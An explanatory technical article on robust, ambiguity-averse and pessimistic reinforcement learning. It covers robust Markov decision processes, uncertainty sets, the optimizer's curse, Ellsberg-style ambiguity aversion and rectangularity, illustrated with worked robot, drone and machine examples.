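# Robust, ambiguity-averse and pessimistic reinforcement learning

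## Planning when the model of the environment may be wrong

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns to choose actions that earn it reward over time. Many agents plan with a model that predicts what each action is likely to lead to. Engineers estimate the model from past records or write it into a simulator, and either way it will contain errors. Robust reinforcement learning methods allow for those errors by considering a range of models consistent with the evidence and looking for a plan that works well across them, often by preparing for the worst one. Researchers also call agents that plan this way ambiguity-averse, a term from economics, or pessimistic, the usual word when the agent has to learn from a fixed set of old data.

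An agent that plans for a bad environment gives up reward in a good one, and much of the research is about reducing that loss.

### Markov decision processes

Nearly all of this work starts from a Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, a reward r(s, a, s′) for that transition, and a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1) that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the transition probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

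A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. Following it produces a stream of rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, and the discounted return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, which varies from run to run because the transitions are random. The policy's value function gives the expected return from each starting state. The best achievable value function V satisfies the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

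V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The value of a state is the immediate reward of the best action plus the discounted expected value of the state it leads to. The equation can be solved by starting with any guess for V and repeatedly replacing it with the result of the right-hand side. Each round cuts the largest error to at most γ times what it was, so the guesses converge to the equation's only solution. A policy that takes the maximizing action in every state under this solution is optimal from every starting state. In the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément (2026) proves that no policy does better, even one that remembers the whole past or randomizes.

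Later sections reuse the following example. A robot has to cross a building. The long path is dry and worth 6 for certain. The short path crosses a wet floor and is worth 10 if the robot stays upright and 0 if it slips. If p is the probability of slipping, the short path has an expected value of 10(1−p). This is an MDP with one state where the robot has a choice, two actions, and one parameter that might be wrong, p. If the robot knew p, it could compare the expected values and take the short path whenever p is below 0.4.

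### Chance and ignorance

A robot that knows its probability of slipping, p, is exactly 0.2 still cannot tell whether it will slip on the next trip. This uncertainty comes from chance, and no amount of data removes it. If the robot doesn't know whether p is 0.05 or 0.5, it also has epistemic uncertainty, which a few hundred trips across the floor would mostly remove.

Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007), in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates*, make the same distinction, between what they call internal and parametric variance. Averaging over many runs cancels internal variance but does not reduce parametric variance. A company with a million robots on the same floor can ignore the luck of each one, but an error in its estimate of p affects its predictions for all of them.

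Small errors in the transition probabilities can cause large errors in the estimated value of a policy, because they compound over time. Under a fixed policy the value function is V = (I − γP)⁻¹r, where P is now the matrix of transition probabilities under that policy, r is the vector of expected one-step rewards and I is the identity matrix. The matrix inverse magnifies errors in P, especially when γ is close to 1. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks down, and γ = 0.98. Its value is about 33.6 if the chance of breakdown is 1% per step, and about 25.3 if the chance is 2%. An increase of one percentage point therefore lowers the value by about a quarter, and the chance of breakdown is hard to estimate because breakdowns are rare.

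Mannor and his co-authors measured the effect on the records of a mail-order catalogue firm with 1.72 million customers. The state summarized how recently and how often a customer had bought and how much they had spent (64 states in all), and the action was to mail a catalogue or not. They split the records into 250 parts of about 657,000 observations each and estimated a separate model from each part. On the full data, the firm's existing mailing policy was worth $28.54 per customer, averaged over states. The 95% interval for the estimates from the parts ran from $26.59 to $30.49, a spread of about 14% even with samples this large. The estimates were right on average to within 11 cents, but this no longer holds when the planner uses the estimated model to choose the policy.

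### Why the chosen plan disappoints

Suppose two actions are both worth exactly 0, and a planner estimates each from n noisy trials with variance 1. Each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the planner picks the higher one, which is on average 1/√(πn) above zero. Mannor and colleagues use this case to show that selection alone creates the bias. The bias grows with the number of options. With three actions worth 0 and errors of standard deviation 1, the chosen action's estimate is on average 0.85 too high. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, describe the same problem for decision analysts, who rank alternatives by estimated value. Researchers in other fields call it the winner's curse.

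The robot can make this mistake too. Suppose the true slip probability is p = 0.5, so the short path is worth 5 and the long one is better. The robot tests the floor ten times and takes the short path only if its estimate of that path's value is above 6, which requires three slips or fewer. This happens about 17% of the time, and each time the estimate is at least 7, so the robot overestimates the short path by at least 2 whenever it takes it.

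In an MDP with many states, overestimation spreads because the maximum in the Bellman equation tends to select actions with overestimated values at every state, and these inflated values then feed into the estimates for earlier states. In the catalogue data, the estimated value of a policy optimized on a model from about 1.6 million observations exceeded its true value by roughly $2.10, or 6.3% of the true optimum of $33.59. This error was a substantial fraction of the real gain available over the firm's existing policy, which was about $5.

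The usual remedy is to evaluate the chosen policy on fresh data. In the catalogue study, where the errors in the two samples were independent, this corrected the forecast. But the chosen policy was still somewhat worse than the best one, and Mannor and his co-authors doubt that any general procedure could fix that, since the data don't contain the information needed.

Fresh data may not correct the forecast of a policy's value. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, examined 55 papers from *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven policies, and found that 53 had evaluated the new policy with an estimated model. They then simulated a programme that assigns refugees to cities to raise employment, in which no assignment could beat a random one. The model-based methods still reported gains of around 60%, in line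 with the 22–75% in published work on the real problem. They also construct cases in which splitting the data fails because the optimizer exploits errors that the model makes in both halves. An overly simple model makes such errors, and so can a regularized model, whose predictions are held back from extremes to avoid fitting noise.

The gains may still be real. After receiving the critique privately, the developers of one of the refugee-matching algorithms produced estimates that need no outcome model, and these did establish gains. But the simulation shows that a large, stable forecast from a model is weak evidence on its own. Most of these studies also concern one-off decisions, where errors at least cannot compound over later steps.

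### Ambiguity aversion

Evaluating a policy more accurately after it has been chosen does not show how to choose it. Economists studied a version of that question long before roboticists did, using examples about drawing balls from urns.

Urn A holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Urn B holds 100 balls, red and black in unknown proportion. A bettor names a colour, draws a ball from one of the urns, and wins a prize if the colours match. Many people would rather bet on urn A, whichever colour they have to name. No single probability of drawing red from urn B can explain this, because red and black would each have to be less than 50% likely, and the two probabilities must add up to 100%.

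The economist Daniel Ellsberg made this preference for known odds, called ambiguity aversion, famous. In the standard theory, due to the statistician Leonard Savage, a consistent person maximizes expected utility under one set of probabilities. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) argued that many reasonable people do not want to conform to this theory, and that their behaviour is deliberate and follows a simple rule. Ambiguity aversion differs from risk aversion, which can arise even when all the odds are known, as when someone takes a sure $9 over a bet with known odds and an expected payout of $10.

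In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin expected utility*, gave the preference a precise form. They set out axioms under which a person acts as if holding a whole set C of probability distributions, and picks the option f that maximizes the lowest expected utility over that set:

max over f of min over q in C of E_q[u(f)]

If C contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6, a bet on urn B scores 0.4 for either colour and a bet on urn A scores 0.5, so the person bets on urn A. When C contains only one distribution, the rule reduces to ordinary expected utility.

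Robust agents apply this rule to models of the environment. In place of C stands an uncertainty set 𝒰 of transition models, and the agent solves

max over π of min over P in 𝒰 of E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … ]

with the expectation taken under policy π and model P. The inner minimum is the policy's robust value. Suilen, Badings and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, a survey, describe the problem as a game in which the agent picks actions and an opponent, whom the literature calls nature, picks the probabilities that hurt most. Nature is a device for calculation, of course. Nobody has to believe that wet floors are malicious.

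Gilboa and Schmeidler's C describes a person's preferences and need not match the evidence. In robust planning, by contrast, an engineer chooses 𝒰, often as a ball around the nominal model (the single best estimate) with a radius ρ large enough to contain the true model with high probability. Choosing 𝒰 this way addresses the overstatement because the policy earns at least its robust value if the true model lies in 𝒰. As Grand-Clément notes, the forecast therefore holds with at least the probability that 𝒰 contains the true model.

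### What the robot should do

Suppose the engineers believe p is 0.05 with probability 0.3, 0.2 with probability 0.6, and 0.5 with probability 0.1. A policy's regret is the best return achievable in the same environment minus the policy's own return, so it measures how much return the robot lost by not knowing p.

| Chance of slipping p | Belief | Short path | Long path | Regret of short | Regret of long |
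|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.3 | 9.5 | 6 | 0 | 3.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 8 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 |

Averaging over the beliefs gives the short path 0.3 × 9.5 + 0.6 × 8 + 0.1 × 5 = 8.15, well above 6. The maxmin rule looks only at the worst row for each path, finds 5 against 6, and sends the robot the long way. Minimax regret, which picks the option whose largest regret is smallest, goes back to the short path: at worst it costs 1, while the long path could cost 3.5. (That is for unmixed choices. A robot that took the short path with probability 7/9 and the long path otherwise would cut the largest regret to 7/9.)

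The worst-case and worst-regret criteria therefore lead to different choices, even though neither uses the beliefs. The maxmin rule gives up 2.15 in expected value to avoid a loss of 1 if p = 0.5, which the engineers consider 10% likely. That is a poor trade if the beliefs are reasonably accurate. If the other two possibilities keep their 1:2 proportion, expected value favours the long path only when the belief in p = 0.5 exceeds about 71%.

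The argument for maxmin is that the beliefs may be unreliable. They might rest on ten trials, or on a guess about a floor nobody has tested, in which case 8.15 is another estimate of the kind that tends to be too high. But this defence is limited, because maxmin is just as sensitive to the engineers' judgement about which models to include in the set. If they remove p = 0.5, the worst case for the short path rises to 8, and the robot takes it.

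### From 1973 to simulators

Grand-Clément traces robust MDPs back to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. Suilen and colleagues also trace them to interval Markov chains, from the mathematical verification of software and hardware, and to bounded-parameter MDPs, from AI. Both give each transition probability a range instead of the single number used in the classical model. The field began to grow quickly in 2005, when Garud Iyengar and, separately, Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui showed that a robust version of the Bellman equation can solve the problem if nature may choose the transition probabilities independently at each state and action.

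Those methods suit problems small enough to write down as a table of states. Deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks for much larger problems, addressed the same problem in two other ways. In the second half of the 2010s, robotics researchers trained policies in simulators whose friction, masses or lighting they varied at random, or against a second agent that learned to disturb the first. Around 2020, pessimism became a leading idea in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try new actions. Methods began to optimize a conservative lower bound on a policy's value instead of the estimate itself. Researchers also returned to regret in simulator training, because an opponent that designs the environment only to lower the agent's return can make the task impossible. An opponent trained to increase regret gains nothing by doing so,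 since every policy has zero regret in an impossible task.

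## Solving a robust Markov decision process

A robust planner looks for the policy with the highest robust value. The uncertainty set 𝒰 usually contains infinitely many models, so the planner cannot test every policy against every model. Even ordinary MDPs have too many policies to try one by one, and the Bellman equation avoids that search by treating one step at a time. *Robust dynamic programming* (Iyengar, 2002) and *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices* (Nilim and El Ghaoui, 2005) extended this method to robust problems in which nature chooses independently at each state and action.

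### The robust Bellman equation

Researchers call this condition sa-rectangularity. Each state-action pair has its own set 𝒰(s, a) of possible next-state distributions, and 𝒰 contains every model that takes one distribution from each set. If a robot has to cross a wet floor and then a ramp, nature can make both as slippery as their sets allow, even if the two are never slippery on the same day. The optimal robust value function then satisfies

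V(s) = maxₐ min over p in 𝒰(s, a) of Σₛ′ p(s′) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

The minimum is the only change from the ordinary Bellman equation. No other change is needed because nature's first choice does not restrict its later ones. The worst value that can follow from each next state s′ is V(s′), whatever nature chose before, so the first-step distribution that is worst given those values is also part of the worst model overall. If the choices were linked, nature might have to choose a milder distribution now to keep a harsher one available later, and V(s′) alone would not determine the worst that could follow.

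The agent does not need to randomize here. Nature picks its distribution after seeing the action, so a random mix of actions earns the average of their worst cases, which is never more than the best of those worst cases. Nilim and El Ghaoui, in *Robustness in Markov Decision Problems with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, also prove that the value of the game is the same whether the agent or nature commits to a strategy first. The equation lets nature pick a new distribution at every visit to a state, but Iyengar shows that this does not help nature against a policy that always acts the same way in the same state.

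### Robust value iteration

The planner solves the equation by repeated substitution, as in an ordinary MDP:

1. Start with any guess V, such as 0 for every state.
2. For each state and action, find the distribution in 𝒰(s, a) that gives the lowest expected value of r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′).
3. For each state, replace V(s) with the highest of these worst-case values.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the values hardly change. The policy takes the action that step 3 selects in each state.

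Suppose the machine, run at full speed, earns 1 per step until it breaks down, with γ = 0.98. Its chance of breakdown at each step is 1% in the nominal model but could be as high as 2%. The operator can also run it gently, which earns 0.8 per step and has a known breakdown chance of 0.5%. Under the nominal model, full speed is worth 33.6 and gentle running is worth 32.1, so an ordinary planner chooses full speed.

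Robust value iteration also chooses full speed at first. A working machine is worth 1 after the first round and 1.96 after the second. But as V grows, a breakdown destroys more future income, so the extra risk at full speed matters more. From round 21, when V has passed 13.6, gentle running is better, and the values then rise to 32.1. The robust policy gives up 1.4 if the nominal model is right and gains 6.9 if the chance of breakdown is really 2%.

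The procedure converges because each round multiplies the largest gap between any two guesses by at most γ. If guesses U and V differ by at most d at every state, their discounted averages under any fixed distribution differ by at most γd. The distribution that is worst for U therefore gives V a discounted average at most γd above U's minimum. V's minimum can be no higher than that average, so it exceeds U's minimum by at most γd. The same holds with U and V swapped, and maximizing over actions does not widen the gap, so the values converge just as they do in an ordinary MDP.

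This is essentially Iyengar's proof, which also gives a stopping rule. If the last round changed no value by more than d, the current values are within γd/(1−γ) of the exact ones. The proof also works with a maximum in place of the minimum, which gives an optimistic value. If the true model lies in 𝒰, the best achievable return lies between the robust value and the optimistic one.

Iyengar tested the method on randomly generated problems of deciding when to stop a process, with 100 or 200 states. At a 95% confidence level, the robust policies earned about 15% less than ordinary policies under the nominal model, but more than 2.5 times as much in the worst case. He called these results preliminary, and random problems may not resemble real ones.

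### The worst next-state distribution

Only step 2 adds new work. Here q is the nominal distribution at one state-action pair, and v(s′) = r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) is the value of landing in s′. The step is to find the p in 𝒰(s, a) that minimizes Σ p(s′)v(s′), which Nilim and El Ghaoui call the inner problem. Its difficulty and the form of its solution depend on the shape of 𝒰(s, a).

Total variation is a popular choice and gives the simplest case. The total variation distance between p and q is half the sum of the absolute differences |p(s′) − q(s′)|, which equals the amount of probability that has to move to turn one into the other. Suppose the next-state values are 10, 6 and 0, with nominal probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. The nominal expectation is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.1 × 0 = 8.2. With a radius of 0.1, nature can move up to 0.1 of probability, and the most damaging move is from the best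 state to the worst. The probabilities become 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and the expectation falls to 7.2. With a radius of 0.8, nature would move all 0.7 from the best state and 0.1 from the middle one to the worst, and the expectation would fall to 0.6.

Nature's search over whole distributions can also become a search over a single number, through what optimizers call duality. For total variation, the worst-case expectation equals

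max over α of { E_q[min(v, α)] − ρ(α − min v) }

where α is a cap on the next-state values, somewhere between the lowest and the highest. In the example the best cap is 10, which gives 8.2 − 0.1 × 10 = 7.2 again. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds its version of robust value iteration on this kind of duality.

The table applies six sets to the same example, each with a radius of 0.1. For the interval set, each probability can therefore move by up to 0.1. The Wasserstein distance also depends on the distances between states, so we assume the three states lie in a row, one unit apart.

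| Set | What the radius limits | Worst probabilities | Worst-case expectation | Can include outcomes with q = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | Probability moved | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.2 | Yes |
| Chi-squared | Σ (p − q)² / q | 0.574, 0.244, 0.182 | 7.2 | No |
| KL | Σ p log(p/q) | 0.52, 0.24, 0.24 | 6.6 | No |
| Wasserstein | Probability moved × distance | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 7.6 | Yes |
| Interval | Change in each probability | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 7.2 | If the interval allows it |
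| Contamination | Share of q that nature replaces | 0.63, 0.18, 0.19 | 7.4 | Yes |

A radius of 0.1 means something different in each row, so the expectations can't be used to rank the sets by caution. In the worst distribution under total variation, the middle state keeps its probability, whereas under chi-squared and KL, nature can lower the expectation further by changing all three probabilities. As long as no probability reaches zero, the chi-squared worst case is E_q[v] − √(ρ Var_q(v)), which penalizes actions whose outcomes vary a lot in value. The KL expectation is lower because the KL ball contains the chi-squared ball of the same radius, which follows from log x ≤ x − 1.

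With the Wasserstein distance, nature moves probability where value drops most per unit of distance. Moving it from the middle state to the worst loses 6 over one unit, while moving it from the best to the worst loses 10 over two, so nature uses its budget on the middle state. This makes sense when nearby states are physically similar and a slightly wrong model mostly lands the robot slightly off target, but someone has to supply a sensible distance between states. *Improved Sample Complexity Bounds for Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers this set as well as total variation and chi-squared sets.

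For intervals, Suilen and colleagues describe a procedure that starts every probability at its lower bound, then assigns the remaining probability to the lowest-valued states first, up to their upper bounds. They require each interval to be exactly zero or have a positive lower bound, so every model in the set allows the same transitions. Intervals are easy to explain to a domain expert, but Nilim and El Ghaoui warn that intervals can describe statistical error very poorly and lead to overcautious policies. They preferred sets based on likelihood and KL divergence. Iyengar likewise built his sets from statistical confidence regions.

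Contamination is the crudest of the six. It replaces a share ρ of the nominal distribution q with an arbitrary distribution, so the worst-case expectation of v is (1 − ρ)E_q[v] + ρ min v.

Some uncertainty sets have no centre or radius. Nilim and El Ghaoui mention a finite list of candidate distributions, where the worst case is found by evaluating each one. *Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Ou and Bi, 2024) reviews sets that constrain moments such as the mean and variance.

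### The KL dual

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from p to q is D(p‖q) = Σ p(s′) log(p(s′)/q(s′)), where p is the candidate distribution and q is the nominal one. It is zero when the two are equal and grows as p puts more weight on outcomes that are unlikely under q. Nature minimizes Σ p(s′)v(s′) over p, subject to D(p‖q) ≤ ρ.

The standard trick is to replace the limit with a price λ > 0 per unit of divergence, so that nature minimizes

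Σ p(s′)v(s′) + λ [ D(p‖q) − ρ ]

over all probability distributions. Setting the derivative with respect to each p(s′) to zero, and making the probabilities sum to 1, gives

p(s′) = q(s′) e^(−v(s′)/λ) / Z, where Z = Σ q(s′) e^(−v(s′)/λ)

Nature multiplies each nominal probability by a factor that shrinks exponentially with the value of the outcome, then rescales. Under this p, log(p/q) equals −v/λ − log Z. When this goes back into the objective, the terms in v cancel and leave −λ log Z − λρ. For any price this is a lower bound on the worst case, because D(p‖q) − ρ is never positive inside the ball. Since the problem is convex, the best such bound is exact:

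worst-case expectation = max over λ ≥ 0 of { −λ log E_q[e^(−v/λ)] − λρ }

At λ = 0 the expression is defined as its limit, the lowest value among outcomes with positive probability under q. Bisection can find the best λ by repeatedly halving the range that contains it. In the example with ρ = 0.1, the best λ is about 8.5, and the formula gives 6.6.

The penalty form fixes λ and drops the radius. Nature can choose any distribution, but each unit of divergence from q adds λ to the objective it minimizes. The resulting value is −λ log E_q[e^(−v/λ)]. When λ is large, this is roughly E_q[v] − Var_q(v)/(2λ), so the agent is slightly averse to variance. When λ is close to 0, the value is close to that of the worst outcome q allows. A fixed radius and a fixed λ can match at one state-action pair, but they generally give different policies because the λ that fits a given radius varies across pairs.

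### Outcomes the nominal model rules out

In the KL solution, nature multiplies each nominal probability by a positive factor, so an outcome with nominal probability zero keeps probability zero. The same is true of every distribution in the ball, because if p gives positive probability to an outcome with q(s′) = 0, then D(p‖q) is infinite and no ball of finite radius contains p. Chi-squared sets have the same limitation, because the chi-squared divergence divides by q(s′).

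Suppose the example has a fourth outcome, an unmapped stairwell worth −20, with nominal probability zero. A total variation ball of radius 0.1 lets nature move 0.1 of probability from the best state to the stairwell, which lowers the expectation to 5.2, while contamination lowers it to 5.4. A Wasserstein ball can also include the stairwell, but the stairwell can receive less probability the farther it is from the states with positive nominal probability. The KL worst case stays at 6.6.

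A larger KL radius does not help. Wang, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets*, show that once the radius reaches log(1/p_min), where p_min is the smallest positive probability in the nominal model, at every step nature can force the worst outcome that has positive probability in that model. Increasing the radius further changes nothing. In the example the threshold is log 10, about 2.3. From there on, the worst case is 0 and the agent is as cautious as it can be about everything except the stairwell.

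This matters in practice because q is usually estimated by the observed frequency of each transition, which is zero for any transition missing from the data. A KL ball around that estimate protects against errors in the probabilities of observed transitions, but not against transitions that have never been observed.

One remedy is to give every outcome a small positive nominal probability. This gives only modest protection. With ρ = 0.1, a KL ball can raise an outcome's probability from 0.1% to about 3.7%, whereas a total variation ball could raise it to 10.1%. Another remedy is to reverse the divergence and require D(q‖p) ≤ ρ, as Nilim and El Ghaoui do in their likelihood model. An outcome with q(s′) = 0 then adds nothing to the sum, and nature can give the stairwell a probability of up to 1 − e^(−ρ), or 9.5% here. No uncertainty set can include the stairwell unless the designer has listed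 it as a state.

Total variation has the opposite problem. Its worst case can depend on states that the nominal environment never visits, and an agent that learns only from that environment cannot learn their value. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection* (2024) calls this support shift. A common fix is to assume that rewards are never negative and that there is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the agent can never leave. The worst case is then to move probability to the fail state, which the agent already knows is worth 0. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) needs the assumption only for its total variation results.

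*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) describes the assumption as mild and gives the example of a robot that falls and cannot get up. The assumption is reasonable for that robot, but it also rules out the stairwell by definition, because nothing unseen can be worse than the known failure.

### Robust problems that reduce to ordinary ones

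Under contamination with a fail state worth 0, the term ρ min v disappears. If rewards also do not depend on the next state, the robust Bellman equation is the ordinary one with discount factor γ(1 − ρ) instead of γ, so the robust agent is equivalent to a less patient one. A radius that looks small for one step can therefore have a severe effect over many. With γ = 0.98 and ρ = 0.1, the discount factor falls to 0.882, which shortens the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − discount factor), from 50 steps to about 8.

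In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) prove that planning against uncertain rewards, with known transitions, is the same as solving a regularized MDP. A regularized MDP subtracts a penalty that depends on the policy from the Bellman equation, often to keep learning stable. If the rewards at a state can change by any vector of length up to α, the penalty is α‖π(s)‖, where ‖π(s)‖ is the length of the vector of action probabilities.

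Suppose two actions earn 6 and 5, and α = 2. If the agent always takes the first action, nature lowers that action's reward by 2, leaving 4. If the agent takes the first action 69% of the time, nature has to divide its budget between the two actions, and the worst case rises to about 4.18. Mixing helps because nature sets both rewards before it sees which action the agent takes, so this set is not sa-rectangular.

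Penalties already popular in deep reinforcement learning fit the same pattern. One of them penalizes the policy π for its KL divergence from a reference policy d. This corresponds to a worst-case change of log(d(a)/π(a)) in the reward of action a, which lowers the rewards of actions that the agent takes more often than the reference policy does. The result helps explain why agents trained with such penalties tolerate some disturbances. But the set of possible rewards depends on the policy, so it does not describe a fixed range of environments, and the result does not cover errors in the transitions.

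For uncertain transitions, Derman and colleagues add a second penalty that grows with the size of the value function, which is why they call the method "twice regularized". The planner then doesn't have to solve the inner problem. In *Twice Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, Derman, Men and colleagues (2023) evaluated a policy on a 5 × 5 grid with each method and got the same values. The evaluation took 0.02 seconds with the penalty and 54.8 seconds with the inner problem.

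Their guarantees hold only for small uncertainty sets. With γ = 0.98 and 100 states, one condition requires a transition radius below about 0.002. Another in effect limits the radius to the smallest transition probability in the nominal model, so it allows no uncertainty at states where that model gives any transition zero probability.

In *Policy Gradient for Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Kumar, Derman and colleagues (2023) use a penalty that depends on the spread of the values instead of their size. For an sa-rectangular set that limits the sum of absolute changes in the transition probabilities, the penalty is the radius times half the range of next-state values. In the example with values 10, 6 and 0, half the range is 5. A total variation radius of 0.1 limits the sum to 0.2, so the penalty is 0.2 × 5 = 1, the same fall as before.

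The formula is exact only if no probability becomes negative. With nominal probabilities of 0.05, 0.85 and 0.1, the best state's probability can fall by only 0.05, so the true loss is 0.8, but the formula gives 1. Kumar and colleagues accept that their sets may include "absurd models" and make policies too cautious, for the sake of speed.

The shortcut can also leave behaviour unchanged. The range in the formula is taken over every state in the environment, so if all state-action pairs have the same radius, they all get the same penalty. This lowers the values without changing their order, so the robust policy is the same as the ordinary one. The radius affects what the agent does only if it is larger for some actions than for others, for example where data are scarce. In the machine example, robust planning changed the decision because full speed was uncertain and gentle running was not.

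## Rectangularity and consistency over time

The robust Bellman equation assumes that the worst-case transition probabilities can be chosen independently at each state, but real uncertainty often links states. A drone in an unknown wind faces the same wind on every delivery. Planners usually ignore such links to keep the problem solvable, which can make their plans more cautious than the evidence requires. The same assumption affects whether an agent that learns something partway through a task will still prefer its original plan.

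### Kinds of rectangular set

Researchers use three main versions of the assumption, which Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2024), in *Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes*, compare:

- In an sa-rectangular set, as before, nature chooses separately for each state-action pair.
- In an s-rectangular set, each state has its own set 𝒰(s), and each member of 𝒰(s) gives a next-state distribution for every action at that state. Links can exist between actions at the same state, but not between states.
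- In an r-rectangular set, every next-state distribution is a weighted average of r shared distributions, called factors: P(s′ | s, a) = u₁(s, a)w₁(s′) + … + uᵣ(s, a)wᵣ(s′). The weights are known, nonnegative and sum to 1. Nature chooses each factor wᵢ from its own set, and one factor can affect many states.

Every sa-rectangular set is also s-rectangular and r-rectangular. The r-rectangular form suits problems with common causes. Joel Goh and colleagues, who introduced it, used robust MDPs to compare the worst-case costs of two screening guidelines for colorectal cancer.

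A test for s-rectangularity is to combine two models from the set into a third that copies one of them at some states and the other everywhere else. An s-rectangular set always contains the third model.

### Why the best policy may be random

Suppose the drone can aim for a pad on its left or a pad on its right. Aiming left succeeds with probability p and aiming right with probability 1 − p, where p depends on the wind and could be anything from 0 to 1. If the drone always aims left, it is certain to fail when p = 0, and if it always aims right, it is certain to fail when p = 1. If it tosses a fair coin to choose, it succeeds with probability 0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5, whatever p is.

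This set is s-rectangular but not sa-rectangular, because the same p determines the outcome of both actions. The robust Bellman equation now has to let the agent choose a mix of actions before nature chooses the model:

V(s) = max over π of min over P in 𝒰(s) of Σₐ π(a | s) Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) [ r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′) ]

In an sa-rectangular version of the problem, nature could make both pads fail, as if the wind blew both ways at once, so no mix would guarantee more than 0.

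Grand-Clément proves that, for convex sets, the agent never has to mix more than d + 1 actions at a state, where d is the dimension of that state's set. The drone has one unknown, so two actions are enough. The exact probabilities can be irrational even when the inputs are simple. In one of his examples, the rewards are whole numbers and γ is 1/2, but the best policy takes one action with probability √3 − 1, or about 0.73.

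He also notes that random policies can be hard to explain in fields such as healthcare, where they would leave part of a patient's treatment to chance. Mixing helps only if nature cannot see the action first, as with uncertain rewards. An opponent who saw which way the drone turned could still hold it to 0.

### What rectangularity costs

Now suppose the drone makes two deliveries, first to a pad on its left and then to a pad on its right. Each successful delivery is worth 1. The wind carries the drone left with probability p and right with probability 1 − p, where p is the same for both deliveries and is known only to lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Without discounting, the expected total is p + (1 − p) = 1 under every model in the set.

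A rectangular planner finds the worst case for each delivery separately. It assumes p = 0.3 for the first and p = 0.7 for the second, so each succeeds with probability 0.3 and the expected total is 0.6. It would therefore choose a van that earned 0.8 for certain, although the drone's expected total is 1 whatever the wind.

The loss arises because the two deliveries have different worst cases. If both pads were on the left, p = 0.3 would be the worst case for both, and the rectangular plan would lose nothing.

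A limit on total error also links states. In the slides *Tractable Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Grand-Clément, Si and Wang (2025) note that limiting the change in each transition probability separately gives a rectangular set, but limiting the sum of all the changes does not. Suppose an environment has 50 states with one action each, and the changes can add up to at most 0.5. The smallest rectangular set that contains all the permitted models allows a change of 0.5 at every state at once, or 25 in total.

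*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (Wang and Si, 2026) gives two more examples. A confidence region around a maximum-likelihood estimate typically constrains all the transition probabilities together, so it allows only smaller errors in some probabilities when the error in another is large. In healthcare, a common factor such as a patient's genetic background can affect many transitions at once.

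### The Ellsberg urn with a hint

Links between states also affect how an agent responds to new information. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are blue or green in an unknown proportion. An agent that follows the maxmin rule judges each option by its worst case. It can bet either that a ball drawn from the urn will be blue or green, or that it will be red or green. The bet on blue or green wins with probability 2/3, whatever the proportion. The bet on red or green wins with probability only 1/3 if the urn has no green balls, so the agent bets on blue or green.

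Someone then draws a ball and says it is not green. If the urn holds b blue balls, the ball is now red with probability 30/(30 + b) and blue with probability b/(30 + b). The agent updates every model in its set this way and recomputes the worst case.

| Bet | Guaranteed chance of winning at the start | Guaranteed chance after "not green" |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or green | 1/3 | 1/3 |

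The agent would now rather have the other bet, so its preferences are not time-consistent. If it can swap, it will hold the bet on red or green whenever the ball is not green. Both bets win when the ball is green, so the result is the same as betting on red or green from the start. The agent's later choice therefore reduces its guarantee from 2/3 to 1/3.

Making the set rectangular removes the reversal by treating the hint and the colour as two separate steps. The probability g that the ball is green lies between 0 and 2/3, and the probability c that a ball known not to be green is red lies between 1/3 and 1. In the real urn, the overall probability of red, (1 − g)c, must equal 1/3. A rectangular set drops this constraint, so it allows g = 0 and c = 1 together, which makes the ball certain to be red. At the start, the bet on blue or green therefore guarantees 0, while the bet on red or green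 guarantees 1/3, so the agent prefers red or green both before and after the hint.

To become consistent, the agent gave up the guaranteed 2/3. It knew the probability of red was 1/3, but its new set allows any probability from 1/9 to 1.

In *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), the economists Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider gave axioms under which a maxmin agent's preferences stay consistent as information arrives, and showed that such an agent's set of probabilities is rectangular. Whether a set is rectangular depends on what the agent will learn and when. If the hint said whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular. Red would have a known probability of 1/3 at the first step, and the proportion of blue to green would matter only at the second, so the agent would lose nothing.

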